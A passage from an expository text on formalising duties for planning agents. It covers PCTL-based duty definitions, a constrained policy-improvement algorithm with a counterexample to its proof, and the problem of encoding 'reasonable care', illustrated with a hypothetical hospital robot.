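4. The agent ought to bring about a result if every action with the highest expected value guarantees that result.

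The result can itself be a statement about probability, such as "with probability at least 0.9, nobody wakes". Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express such statements.

This logic can distinguish the two robots with identical traces. Suppose the penalties are again 5 for waking a patient and 2 for leaving a waking unreported, which gives the detour a value of 9 and crossing the ward a value of 8.76. If the detour is open, it is the only optimal action and guarantees that nobody wakes, so the robot ought to see to it that nobody wakes. If the detour is closed, the robot can only cross the ward, which does not guarantee that nobody wakes, so it does not have this duty. The same trace therefore violates a duty in the first hospital but not in the second.

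However, the duty depends on the values. Without the penalties, crossing is worth 10 and the detour 9, so the robot ought to cross. If it then wakes somebody, it ought to leave without reporting the incident. An agent that always acts optimally meets all its duties by definition, so the values have to be right first.

Makarova and Abbas therefore separate the reward for the agent's task from a second, implicit reward that underlies its duties. They never construct the second reward, and they point out a possible circularity. If no step-by-step reward can capture a duty, deciding which histories are better would require a logical criterion, and that criterion could replace the reward.

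Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also define duties for whole policies. Under their definition, the agent ought to bring about whatever every optimal policy guarantees. Their program finds an optimal policy, removes all other actions from the MDP and uses Storm to check the formula. In the published results, this took 21 to 25 seconds per formula for a model with 50,000 states. If several policies are optimal, the program checks only one of them, so it can report a duty that does not meet the definition.

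### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm searches for the policy with the highest task reward among those that satisfy a PCTL formula. The formula might require that, with probability at least λ, the agent reaches a goal without entering a hazard first. The designer supplies this formula, so the algorithm does not derive any duty from the agent's options. It works as follows:

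1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. For each state, calculate the probability of success under the current policy.
3. For each action in that state, average the success probabilities of the possible next states, and keep the action if the average is at least λ.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if this improves on the current policy.
5. Repeat until no state changes.

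According to the main theorem, the final policy satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, so changing the action in any one state cannot increase the reward without breaking the constraint, though changing the actions in two states together might.

The researchers tested the algorithm on two small models, with four and six states. In the smaller model, it found the best policy for both formulas they tried. In the larger one, under one formula, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices helped it escape such local optima. Even so, under the other formula it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

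The proof has a gap, as a small counterexample (not from the paper) shows. Suppose the hospital robot must reach "out" with probability at least 0.95. At the door, it can leave for a reward of 10 or step back into a corridor, where a charger gives it a reward of 5 per visit and the only exit leads back to the door. The first policy is to leave. Under that policy, the robot is also certain to reach "out" from the corridor, so step 3 permits stepping back. With γ = 0.9, visiting the charger once and then leaving is worth 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.1, which is more than 10, so the algorithm switches. The new policy sends the robot back and forth forever, so it never reaches "out". Later passes do not correct this, because the printed update calculates the door's success probability from the corridor's and the corridor's from the door's, so both stay at 1.

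Step 3 can also be too strict. Under the hospital's 5 per cent limit, λ is 0.95. At (door, pending), reporting succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaving with probability 0, so the algorithm permits no action. But a robot that reports every waking complies in 98 per cent of runs. A designer can fix both problems by checking the whole policy from the starting state before accepting each switch, which takes more computation.

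The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities. It considers only deterministic policies, so it would miss the policy of reporting five out of six wakings, which earns the most within the hospital's limit.

Choosing the threshold λ is a separate problem. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a drone that carries hazardous material through strong winds and must avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. The label "playground" records where the drone flies, but one flight over the playground does not prove that its policy breaks the rule. Avoiding the playground reduced the drone's expected utility from 142 to almost 120. The researchers write that the threshold should reflect the risk that the people affected are willing to accept, which no logic can determine.

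### Reasonable care

Suppose the hospital requires the robot to "take reasonable care not to wake patients". Legal theorists call terms like "reasonable care" open-textured because no list of facts drawn up in advance settles every case. A designer could add a label "reasonable_care" and require it whenever the robot crosses the ward. The resulting formula would be easy to check, but the label would record a verdict, as a "violation" label would, and hide the judgement needed to reach it.

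A constitutive norm makes the judgement easier to examine. The designer could write that crossing at less than half a metre per second with dimmed lights counts as reasonable care. But a robot with a squeaking wheel could meet this definition and still wake the whole ward. The designer can add labels for squeaks and for other problems as they appear, which improves the definition but never completes it.

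The measure of intention also depends on a judgement of what is reasonable. A car that never moves won't hit anybody, so comparison with every possible policy could make ordinary driving look dangerous. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore exclude "unreasonably slow-moving cars". In their test, they consider only policies that stop the car only when a pedestrian is within 15 metres. A different distance could change the intention quotient and therefore the verdict.

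Baum and colleagues' moral judge corrects the agent case by case, which is closer to how courts develop such terms. However, each rule's condition must be a label. If the judge objects that the robot should have waited because a patient had just had surgery, the agent can learn this rule only if it has a label for recent surgery. Horty's logic can then apply the judge's decisions to later cases, but it cannot establish whether those decisions were right. The main difficulty is deciding what care is reasonable. People have to do this outside the formalism, and two hospitals may decide differently.

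Lawmakers can avoid part of this difficulty by regulating observable conduct. A speed limit is cruder than a duty to drive carefully, because it forbids some harmless driving and allows some dangerous driving. But drivers know in advance what it requires, and a camera can check whether they comply. The hospital could set a maximum speed on the ward and ban crossings between midnight and 5 a.m., then have a nurse review any wakings that still occur. The program could enforce the fixed rules using the labels, and the nurse could use the same log as evidence.
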